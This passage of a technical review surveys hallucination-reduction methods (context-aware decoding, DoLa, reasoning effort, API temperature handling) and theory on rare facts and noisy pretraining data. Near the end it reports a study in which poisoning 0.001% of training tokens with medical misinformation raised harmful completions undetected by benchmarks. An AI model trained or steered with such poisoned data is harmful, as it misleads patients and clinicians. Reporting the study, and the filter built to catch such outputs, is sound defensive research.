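| Correct | Four | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Wrong | Two | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | Three | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Wrong | Four | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

In the first case with α = 1, the score for "Three" is 0.45 × 0.45/0.15 = 1.35. The same calculation gives 0.31 for "Two" and 0.05 for "Four". Dividing 1.35 by the total of 1.71 gives "Three" a probability of 0.79, which corrects the model's outdated answer.

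With the wrong document, it doubles the probability of the false answer, from 0.40 to 0.80. Greedy decoding would still have given the correct answer, "Three". Faithfulness to the document improves in both cases, but factuality improves only with the correct document and declines with the wrong one.

NQ-Swap, one of the benchmarks with the largest gains, rewards this behaviour. It takes questions with a supporting document, replaces the correct name in the document with a random one, and counts the random name as the right answer. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, and from 23.8% to 34.0% with the original documents. A model that repeats an altered document is following its source, which a company answering questions from its own manuals may want, but NQ-Swap doesn't measure how often the answers are true.

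The gain also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5-11B improved only from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap, so the method removed 15% of its errors, compared with 31% of LLaMA's. On the original documents, FLAN's score fell by three points, which Shi and colleagues attribute to FLAN having been trained on that dataset.

They used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 where documents contradict the model's memory. In news summaries by LLaMA-30B, an automatic factuality score rose by 11.0 points on one dataset and 18.7 on another. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed a competing method in *HICD*, so they had no reason to favor this one. When they reran it on the second dataset with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score rose from 46.5 to 63.2.

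Context-aware decoding can introduce an error even when the document is accurate. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, collected cases in which the method changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One question asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered Michael Gambon from memory, the document also named Gambon, and ordinary decoding with the document kept that answer. Context-aware decoding changed it to Richard Harris, the first actor.

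The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the document lowers Gambon's probability from 0.90 to 0.80 and, because it mentions a first actor, raises Harris's from 0.02 to 0.15. With α = 1, Gambon gets 0.80 × 0.80/0.90 = 0.71 and Harris gets 0.15 × 0.15/0.02 = 1.13. An answer that was already probable without the document cannot rise much, so a small increase in an improbable answer can overtake it.

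Tao and Agrawal's test separates this harm from the benefit. It has three sets of 300 questions. The model could already answer the questions in the first two sets, and the documents restate the answer in the first set and are misleading in the second. In the third set, the documents supply an answer the model lacked. With context-aware decoding and two adaptive versions of it, misleading documents led the model to answer many questions incorrectly that it could otherwise answer.

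However, the third group can only show errors that the method introduces, not gains over ordinary decoding, because the researchers included only questions that ordinary decoding answered correctly with the document.

Tao and Agrawal's own method first checks whether to combine the two predictions. If the predictions agree and the model is confident without the document, the method ignores the document. If the model is confident with the document, the method uses ordinary decoding. It applies the contrast only in the remaining cases, which they report were rare.

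None of these experiments varied the temperature, but we can predict its effect from the example. Given the correct document, ordinary greedy decoding always answers "Two", while context-aware greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, "Three". The method raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.45 to 0.79 at T = 1 and from 0.42 to 0.60 at T = 2, so the gain shrinks as the temperature rises. If ordinary greedy decoding already answers a question correctly with the document, the method can help only when the program samples. The average effect of temperature would therefore depend on the mix of questions, and the gains would be largest at temperature zero on a benchmark made up mostly of conflicts.

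### DoLa

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works without a source document. A language model builds up its prediction through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-7B. Applying the model's final step to an earlier layer shows what the prediction would have been at that point. For easy words the prediction settles early, but for names and dates it often keeps changing in the last few layers. The researchers take this late change as a sign of factual knowledge and try to amplify it.

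For each token, the program compares the last layer, N, with a set of earlier layers and selects the one whose prediction differs most, M. The new score of a token x is

log q_N(x) − log q_M(x),

where q is the probability at that layer. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability drop out, which is the same cut as min-p sampling with 0.1.

In the Declaration example, suppose "July" had a probability of 0.45 at the earlier layer and 0.40 at the end, while "August" rose from 0.05 to 0.30. The ratios are 0.89 and 6, so "August" now ranks first. In the paper, LLaMA-33B gave 4 July as the date of signing with greedy decoding and 2 August with DoLa. But if a popular misconception gains probability in the late layers, DoLa will amplify it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation learned in training.

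A 2023 paper reported gains of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in the share of answers that graders rated both truthful and informative. A refusal such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, so the gain combines fewer falsehoods with fewer abstentions, which the table shows separately.

| Model | Not truthful, ordinary | Not truthful, DoLa | Refusals, ordinary | Refusals, DoLa | Gain in truthful and informative answers |
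|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 69.6% | 57.9% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 13.9 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.2% | 51.2% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 12.2 points |
| LLaMA-33B | 37.5% | 43.6% | 38.1% | 8.2% | 17.4 points |
| LLaMA-65B | 49.8% | 45.7% | 19.1% | 4.8% | 14.4 points |

LLaMA-33B, the model with the largest reported gain, gave more false answers with DoLa than without it. It had refused 38% of the questions without DoLa, but with DoLa it attempted most of those and got many wrong. Its attempted answers still became more reliable, with the truthful share rising from 39% to 52% if every refusal counted as truthful. DoLa reduced hallucination in the other three models by 4 to 12 points.

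An older form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts a smaller model's predictions, had the opposite effect on refusals. With LLaMA-7B as the smaller model, it cut LLaMA-33B's untruthful answers to 18.5%, but the larger model then refused 63% of the questions.

The best earlier layers to contrast with also depend on the task. Layers in the upper part of the stack worked best for short factual answers, and lower layers worked best for long passages and mathematics. Chuang and colleagues used validation questions to choose the range of layers for most tasks. Gains outside TruthfulQA were smaller, at 1 to 4 points on a set of reasoning questions, and LLaMA-7B lost 0.3 points on school mathematics. The researchers found no improvement in factuality with a small GPT-2 model.

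Later comparisons support DoLa's gain on TruthfulQA but show little benefit on other tests. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 23.6% to 32.0%. On HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text, it lowered LLaMA-7B's score from 77.6% to 75.2% and Llama-2-7B's from 78.3% to 69.3%. DoLa raised the factuality score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's news summaries by about one point, while context-aware decoding raised it by nearly 17. In the medical study, DoLa scored below greedy decoding on four of the five tasks, mostly by small margins.

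Shi, Yang and colleagues reported the worst result, in which DoLa reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's FActScore from 44.7% to 36.4% and the model often failed to end its answers. Chuang and colleagues had added a penalty on repeated tokens because DoLa tends to produce repetitive text. The 2024 comparison did not study DoLa with such a penalty, which may explain part of the drop. The model's base version did about as well with DoLa as with greedy decoding on several other tasks, so the failure seems to depend on the chat model.

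DoLa can also weaken systems that abstain when confidence is low, because it can make a model's uncertainty a poorer guide to which answers are bad. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, tested how well two measures of uncertainty separated good answers from bad ones in three chat models. In five of the six combinations, the separation was worse with DoLa than with greedy decoding. With Llama-3-8B, for instance, the average score fell from 23.6 to 19.7, where 100 would be perfect.

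DoLa increased the models' apparent confidence without a matching rise in quality. Contrastive search, which penalises tokens too similar to the preceding text, did slightly better than greedy decoding on average. Hashimoto and colleagues considered only deterministic methods in their main tests. DoLa's more peaked probabilities should make its output less sensitive to temperature, but none of these comparisons tested it across a range of temperatures.

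### Contrastive methods in 2026

Researchers continue to vary what they contrast in contrastive decoding. *HICD* spreads out the attention of selected heads to produce a version of the model that hallucinates more, then subtracts that version's predictions from the original model's. DeCoRe, which the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes, contrasts a model with a partly masked copy of itself. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another contrastive method for keeping output faithful to documents.

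Tests of these methods lag behind the newest models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) compares its method with DoLa on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Tao and Agrawal tested context-aware decoding on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also gave documents to GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. As with the open models, misleading documents led these models to get some questions wrong that they had otherwise answered correctly. Tao and Agrawal could not try the contrastive methods on the GPT models because OpenAI does not expose the token scores. Outside researchers can therefore test these methods only on open models, and it is unknown how much they would help the strongest commercial models.

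*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucination in models that take images as well as text. It attributes the reported gains to a change in decoding behaviour, and recommends comparing every such method with greedy decoding and with a control in which the contrast carries no meaningful information. Chuang and colleagues ran a similar control for DoLa by picking the earlier layer at random. This gave worse results than using no contrast, so DoLa's gains depend on which layer it subtracts.

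## Reasoning effort in models without a temperature setting

Many current commercial models write out reasoning before they answer. Their providers have largely withdrawn the temperature and top-p settings and instead offer reasoning effort, which controls how many tokens a model may produce before answering. Temperature changes how each token is chosen, so findings about it cannot be assumed to apply to effort.

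### Which models still accept a temperature

| Model | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Works with effort "none", causes an error at any other level |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Supported only with effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported, because these models have no "none" level |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Works |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Causes an error |
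| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Has no effect and causes no error |

The same rules apply to top-p. The OpenAI rows come from two OpenAI developer guides, *Using GPT-5.4* and *Using GPT-6*. The default reasoning effort is "none" for GPT-5.4 and "medium" for GPT-6.1 Terra, so a team that moves a temperature test from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.1 Terra has to set the effort to "none" explicitly.

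Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* confirm that the change began for Claude with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In August, Anthropic also removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the main request methods of its Python library. Google deprecated the three settings in a notice dated 21 July 2026. According to Google, the change also applies to all later Gemini releases, and future generations will return an error if the settings are used. Temperature tests should therefore be impossible on Gemini 4 as well.

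Before Google disabled the temperature setting, it strongly recommended the default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google gave no figures, but the warning is consistent with the loops that Roig measured in open-weight models at low temperatures. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning also has more opportunities to loop than one that answers briefly.

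### How an ignored setting looks like robustness

If a service ignores a setting instead of returning an error, an experiment can finish with a misleading result. Suppose a team tests Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Google's reference page for the model, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, lists a default temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. If the service applies those defaults instead of the requested values, all three tests use the same settings. Their hallucination rates will differ only by chance, and the team may wrongly report that the model is robust to temperature.

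A test of a mitigation method would go wrong in the same way. The method's gain would be about equal at all three supposed temperatures, so the measured interaction between method and temperature would be near zero for any method. Voting has no effect at a true temperature of zero, so a gain from voting at a supposed zero suggests that the model is still sampling.

A service that returns errors for some unsupported settings may silently ignore others. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, returns an error for custom repetition penalties but ignores a custom temperature, so the lack of an error is weak evidence that a setting took effect.

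The route to the model matters too. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's own interface returns an error. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its main effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who used that setting to compare low and high effort before then was comparing a model with itself. (A second setting, called verbosity, did change the effort.)

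### A check with repeated answers

A tester can detect an ignored temperature by sending one prompt many times at the lowest and highest values the service accepts, then comparing how often the answers agree. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent runs agree with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

In the Bank of Canada example, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so this gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The table compares a temperature setting that takes effect with one that the service ignores, using T = 1 instead.

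| Temperature sent | Agreement if the setting works | Agreement if the service ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 46% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 37% | 46% |

Twenty runs at temperature zero would be enough in this case. If the service ignored the setting, all twenty would return "raise" in only about one of every 27,000 such sets (0.6²⁰).

The prompt must have several plausible answers. If the top answer has a probability of 0.99, twenty runs at T = 1 will all agree 82% of the time, so identical answers would be almost no evidence about whether the setting works. A request for an invented name or the first line of a story works better than a factual question. Agreement at T = 0 may fall slightly short of 100% even when the setting works, so the test should look for a clear gap in agreement between the two extremes.

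Counting reasoning tokens is the equivalent check for effort. Anthropic has reported this number with each response since May 2026. If the average count is the same at low and high effort, either the service did not apply the setting or the questions did not need more reasoning.

### What an effort level controls

Effort is set by named levels that have no units. Anthropic defines effort as control over how many tokens Claude uses when responding, which covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Higher effort may therefore produce longer answers with more statements, and so more chances for error. The number of hallucinations counted per answer could rise even if each statement became more reliable.

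A model may also skip reasoning entirely on some questions. According to AWS documentation from the period of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude always thinks at high effort, may skip thinking for very simple queries at medium effort, and skips it for simple tasks at low effort. Hallucination benchmarks usually consist of short factual questions, which look simple whether or not the model knows the answer. The amount of reasoning on such a benchmark might therefore hardly differ between low and medium effort.

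The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest levels, and advises developers to repeat their effort tests. The default level also changed from high to medium, so a comparison of the two models without an explicit effort setting would vary both the model and the level.

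Some effort levels are not distinct on every model. OpenRouter offers "high", "xhigh" and "max", but it substitutes "high" for the other two on older Claude models that lack them. A sweep over all three levels on such a model would show a plateau because the setting never changed. Even when the levels are distinct, the limit on output length can distort the result, because reasoning counts towards it. If a model runs out of tokens before it answers and the grader counts the missing answer as an abstention, higher effort will appear to make the model more cautious.

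Some models have no setting without reasoning to compare against. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 always have thinking switched on, although the model still determines how much it does. GPT-5.4 has a "none" level, but OpenAI recommends prompting the model to outline its steps when using it. Such a prompt makes "none" a poor baseline because it moves some of the reasoning into the visible answer.

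These restrictions also prevent a full test of temperature and effort together. GPT-5.4 has five effort levels, so a test at three temperatures would need 15 combinations. Only seven are available, three at "none" and one at each of the other four levels, where temperature is fixed. Testing whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to temperature requires a model that lets users vary both settings, which in practice mostly means an open-weight one.

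### Recalling a fact and working one out

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.4 includes the question of how much gold it would take to coat the Statue of Liberty in a layer one millimetre thick. The model has to recall the statue's surface area and the density of gold, then calculate the weight. Each 1,000 square metres of surface needs one cubic metre of gold, or about 19.3 tonnes. Written reasoning steps make a multiplication error less likely. But if the model uses half the true area, its answer will be half the true weight, and rechecking the multiplication will not reveal the mistake.

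Reasoning can still help somewhat with recall. A model may write down related facts that make the right answer more probable, or detect that its first answer conflicts with something else it has learned. For an isolated fact, such as a private person's birthday, the best outcome is usually for the model to abstain.

Reasoning can also make hallucination worse, because an early guess shapes the text that follows it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) describes cases in which longer reasoning added support for a wrong first idea and led to an overconfident answer.

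In tests of 2025 models on two sets of factual questions, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy, and in many cases it increased hallucination. When hallucination fell, it was usually because the model abstained after reasoning for longer, not because it recalled more facts. Some other models began attempting questions they had previously declined, and got many of them wrong. Turning reasoning on still worked better than leaving it off, and the disappointing results came from increasing it further. The size of the effect may well be different in current models.

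Extra reasoning is more promising when the input includes the relevant documents, because the model can use the extra steps to check an answer against the text instead of elaborating on a guess. For example, it can list a landlord's leases before counting them, or go through a lease's clauses and find that none mentions a pet deposit. Qwen3.5-397B's very low fabrication rates in Lewis's document test are consistent with this, but they do not show how much its reasoning mode contributed.

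### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Since every reply is right, wrong or an abstention, the three shares add up to 100%, and

change in wrong answers = −(change in right answers) − (change in abstentions).

A change in either term can reduce hallucination. The figures below are invented, and each of the last three rows shows a possible result of raising reasoning effort.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of attempts |
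|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| High effort, more facts recalled | 55% | 25% | 20% | 69% |
| High effort, more caution | 40% | 25% | 35% | 62% |
| High effort, more attempts | 48% | 47% | 5% | 51% |

The second and third rows have the same hallucination rate, but the user gets more right answers only in the second row. Accuracy among attempted questions rises in both, so it doesn't distinguish them well. In the last row, a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show an eight-point improvement, even though wrong answers rose by seven points.

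On SimpleQA, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave fewer wrong answers than o4-mini only because it abstained more often, though this compares two models rather than two effort levels of the same model.

As with temperature, the totals can hide changes that offset each other. If higher effort turns ten wrong answers into right ones and ten right answers into abstentions, the number of right answers stays the same, and the model seems only to have abstained on ten questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. A question-by-question comparison would reveal both changes, provided that the tester repeats each effort level often enough to measure how much the answers vary when effort stays the same.

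### Instructions to abstain in reasoning models

A broad instruction against guessing can suppress useful reasoning along with hallucination. Google warns in its Gemini 3 guidance that "do not infer" or "do not guess" may cause the model to fail at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. Its example is "What was the profit? Do not infer." If a report gives revenue and costs but no profit, the model may not subtract one from the other. Google recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text without using outside information.

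Google also suggests a two-step prompt for requests that invite invention, such as a question about an obscure place. The model first verifies that it has the information, and if it cannot, it replies "No Info" and stops. Its reasoning therefore addresses whether an answer exists before it gives one. Google publishes no error rates for either technique. The first should matter most on questions that a model can work out, and the second on questions of recall, so a benchmark with only one kind of question could easily misjudge both.

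## Pretraining data: rare facts, errors and noise

Temperature, decoding and reasoning effort all act on a finished model. The facts a model can recall depend on its training, which is mostly pretraining on web text. The common label "low quality" covers at least four problems in training text, and they have different effects.

| Problem | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random garbage | A web page that a program decoded into nonsense | Wastes training, with little effect on facts in small amounts |
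| False statements | A site that gives the wrong dose of a drug | The model may learn the error and repeat it |
| Facts that appear only once | A private person's birthday in one obituary | The model learns to produce facts of this type but often has to guess the details |
| Low-value text | Menus, advertisements, repeated legal notices | Takes up training that more informative text could have used |

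Cleaning the data cannot solve the problem of hallucinated birthdays when a person's birthday appears only in a single obituary, even if that obituary is accurate and well written.

### Why rare facts lead to hallucination

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models must hallucinate even if every sentence in their training data is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule or pattern can predict. It applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with any given probability have, on average, that same frequency in real text.

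The argument starts from monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, assuming for simplicity that each document states at most one fact. The Good-Turing estimate, a classic result in statistics, implies that this rate is close to the share of future documents that will state a fact missing from the training data. If many facts have appeared only once so far, many more have probably not appeared yet.

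A calibrated model must therefore assign about that much probability to statements that are not in its training data. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of this probability goes to hallucinations.

Suppose each text in a collection states one person's birthday. Ada's birthday makes up 40% of the texts, Ben's makes up 30%, and the birthdays of 300 private people make up 0.1% each. A training set of ten texts contains Ada's birthday four times, Ben's three times, and three private people's birthdays once each. Three of the ten texts state a birthday that appears only once, so the monofact rate is 30%. The 297 people missing from the training set account for 29.7% of the collection.

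A calibrated model that has learned everyone's name will write about those 297 people 29.7% of the time. It has no information about their birthdays, so it is right once in 365 attempts, and 29.6% of its output is false. The table compares it with two uncalibrated models, one that gives the five known birthdays twice as much weight relative to everything else and one that only repeats its training texts.

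| Model | Share of output about unseen people | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 29.7% | 29.6% | 0 |
| Double weight on known birthdays | 17.4% | 17.4% | 12.3 points |
| Recites training texts | 0% | 0% | 29.7 points |

Miscalibration is the amount of probability that must be moved to make the model calibrated. In this example, miscalibration rises by about one point for each point of hallucination that a model avoids.

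The general result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With ten documents the last term is 2.2, so the formula proves nothing about the example, which only illustrates the mechanism. With a million documents it is 0.007, or 0.7 points. The term before it is tiny for lunches, because there are vastly more false combinations of person, food, place and time than true ones. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 300/364, or 82 points, which cancels most of the bound.

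The bound does not cover facts that the training data repeat, or facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear in many reference lists, so invented references must have another cause, perhaps a model's limited capacity. The bound also concerns factuality rather than faithfulness. They see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its input, since a program could check the answer against the document.

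### The 2025 version and the objections

*Why language models hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper whose authors include Kalai and Vempala, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It counts the questions that are answered exactly once in the training data. If these make up 20% of the training examples about birthdays, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

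The new version also gives a higher minimum error rate for birthdays. The term that was 82 percentage points falls to 2/364, or about 0.5 points, and with a billion training examples the remaining sampling term is also about 0.5 points. A calibrated model would then have an error rate of at least 19%. The researchers also describe a calibrated procedure with an error rate just under 20%, so the minimum for all calibrated models can't be much higher than 19%.

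They derive this from a more general result. A model's probabilities can be used to test whether a statement is valid, and the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on that test, minus small terms and the model's miscalibration. The result also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials.

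The paper also explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If raising or lowering the probability of a whole group of statements would improve the model's predictions, training normally makes that change.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. The OpenAI paper gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in this sense. The paper limits its conclusion to base models, since later training can teach a model to abstain while making it less calibrated.

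However, giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) call the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data the innovation rate. They show that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model with a positive innovation rate will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, the birthday model with double weight on known facts is poorly calibrated but still hallucinates 17.4% of the time.

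A more serious limitation is the framework's definition of a fact, which, as Das and Srivastava note, covers anything that the source of the training data could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves no room for inference from known facts. Monofacts are also hard to count in a real corpus because the same fact can appear in many wordings. The bound is better at explaining why models guess than at predicting a particular chatbot's hallucination rate.

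It also describes sampling at a temperature of 1. At T = 0.5, the calibrated birthday model would almost never hallucinate, but only because it would write almost only about Ada and Ben. If a user asked for the birthday of one of the 297 unseen people, all 365 dates would be equally probable, so the model would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right at any temperature and with any of the general-purpose decoding rules.

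### Repeating a few training examples

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They drew the number of copies of each fact from Pareto distributions, in which a few facts are very common and most are rare, and changed the monofact rate by changing the shape of the distribution.

Their simplest model learned film records, each consisting of an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. It chose each item based only on the previous one, so it could combine parts of several true records into a false one. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

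Miao and Kearns then deliberately repeated some examples to make the model overconfident. Duplicating 312 of 5,000 film records (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Repetition gives known records more probability and leaves less for uncertain combinations, as in the birthday model with double weight. Duplicating every record had no effect, since the relative frequencies stayed the same. The benefit was largest when the monofact rate was high.

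They also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The reduction of up to 40% comes from T5-small, a Google model. At a monofact rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training lowered its hallucination rate by roughly that much.

Miscalibration rose and stayed high. In a wider comparison of settings, the researchers favoured a data distribution with a monofact rate of about 27%. They report that it reduced hallucination by up to 38%, increased miscalibration by up to 17% and required 1.5 times the usual compute. Repetition also stopped recall from improving. When the researchers prompted the model for a specific fact, its error rate stayed about where it was before the repetition, whereas without repetition it kept falling slowly.

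The 40% figure may not apply to current chatbots. Most of these are decoder-only models like GPT-2, which read and write text with a single next-token predictor, whereas T5 has a separate component for reading the input. In GPT-2, early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased it. Repetition at both stages had little effect in any of the four models.

These tests also measure how often a model hallucinates when it writes freely. A model can lower this rate by writing more often about facts it has learned, which does not help a user who asks about one it hasn't. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become biased towards the repeated examples. They suggest repeating monofacts instead of random examples, but did not test this.

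They argue that their results challenge the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. However, the Good-Turing estimate assumes that documents are independent, and copies are not. Duplicating every document would reduce the monofact rate to zero without adding any new facts.

The evidence on frequency in real pretraining data is observational. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that prompts with wording more common in the pretraining data are, on average, less likely to produce hallucinations. It also cites earlier work in which models answered less accurately about people and things that rarely appear in the data. Rare subjects may be harder for other reasons, so these findings do not isolate the effect of frequency.

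### Random noise and average loss

Experiments on noisy pretraining usually measure loss instead of hallucination. Loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.87 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.87, or 5.7%.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens. With 5% noise, loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%. With 20% noise it rose by about 1%, and training did not collapse. They argue that random and normal text hardly overlap, so learning to predict the next token in nonsense has little effect on a model's predictions in ordinary sentences.

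Noise inside real sentences does more damage. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) also trained GPT-2 on web text, but replaced individual tokens with random ones. When half the tokens were wrong, loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59, or 25%. They call this a modest increase, although it halves the typical probability of the right token, from 5.7% to 2.8%.

The model may still have learned the clean text almost as well. If half of the next tokens in training are random, a good predictor will assign half its probability to random tokens. That alone raises the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, close to the measured rise of 0.72. Since the random half is spread over about 50,000 tokens, the most probable token would rarely change. Greedy decoding would produce nearly the same text as before, while sampling at T = 1 would pick a random token about half the time. Noisy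 training data may therefore make a model much more sensitive to temperature, though Peng and Jin did not test this.

Peng and Jin kept the amount of clean text constant by adding training, and at the highest noise level the model needed batches twelve times as large to train stably. For a developer with a fixed budget, noise would also displace clean text. They separately trained translation and summarisation models on examples written by a partly trained model. When half of the examples were flawed, loss rose by 31.5% in translation and 17.9% in summarisation. They attribute the smaller rise in summarisation to its much longer source texts, which give the model more information to work from, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

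Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to a standard formula for predicting loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and Q is the share of text samples without added noise. The other letters are constants. From 63 training runs for each task, the researchers estimated γ at about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for ordinary language modelling. They interpret a γ below 1 as robustness to moderate noise.

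For language modelling, however, β was also about 0.40, so halving Q has the same effect as halving D. A corpus in which half the samples are noisy trains the model about as well as its clean half would alone. With ten billion tokens, the fitted formula gives a loss of 3.60 for clean data and 3.65 for half-noisy data. With 100 million tokens, it gives 4.42 and 4.73, so noise raises the loss more when data are scarce.

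These results show little about hallucination, because a fact often depends on a single token among many thousands. Suppose the key token of one fact makes up a millionth of the test text, and a training error cuts its probability from 0.9 to 0.01. The loss on that token rises by ln 90, or 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000045. In GPT-2, 5% random noise raised the average loss by about 0.006, which is as much as about 1,300 such errors would raise it.

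Loss can also be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Ru and colleagues tested their models on classifying text by sentiment or topic, and average accuracy was 71.2% without noise in the training data and 71.3% with 20% noise. They also trained a model on data with 5% noise drawn from a narrower range of tokens. It had lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% ordinary random noise, but its accuracy was also lower, at 69.8% compared with 71.1%.

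### False statements

Errors in training data may cancel out if they are all different. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on 5,000 mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random, and in another all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and every possible wrong one, then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

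With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. With the consistent false rule, models of all four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false solutions being shorter. The models did not filter out these consistent errors, although they partly filtered out one other false rule that altered only the first multiplication.

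Krestnikov warns that comparing the correct solution with just one wrong solution makes the preference for truth look three to four times as large. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 50% and five wrong answers have 10% each. The correct answer is five times as likely as any one wrong answer, but sampling at T = 1 still gives a wrong answer half the time. Greedy decoding would always give the correct answer. If all the errors were the same, the right and wrong answers would each have 50%, and greedy decoding could give the wrong one. A low temperature should therefore help more with scattered errors than with a widely repeated misconception.

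Even a very small amount of targeted falsehood in the training data can do harm. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

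This is compatible with the small effect of random noise, because random tokens are spread over all subjects and do not support any particular claim, whereas misinformation repeats plausible claims about one subject. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's output against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and about a fifth of its warnings were false alarms.

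### Low-value text and the cost of filtering

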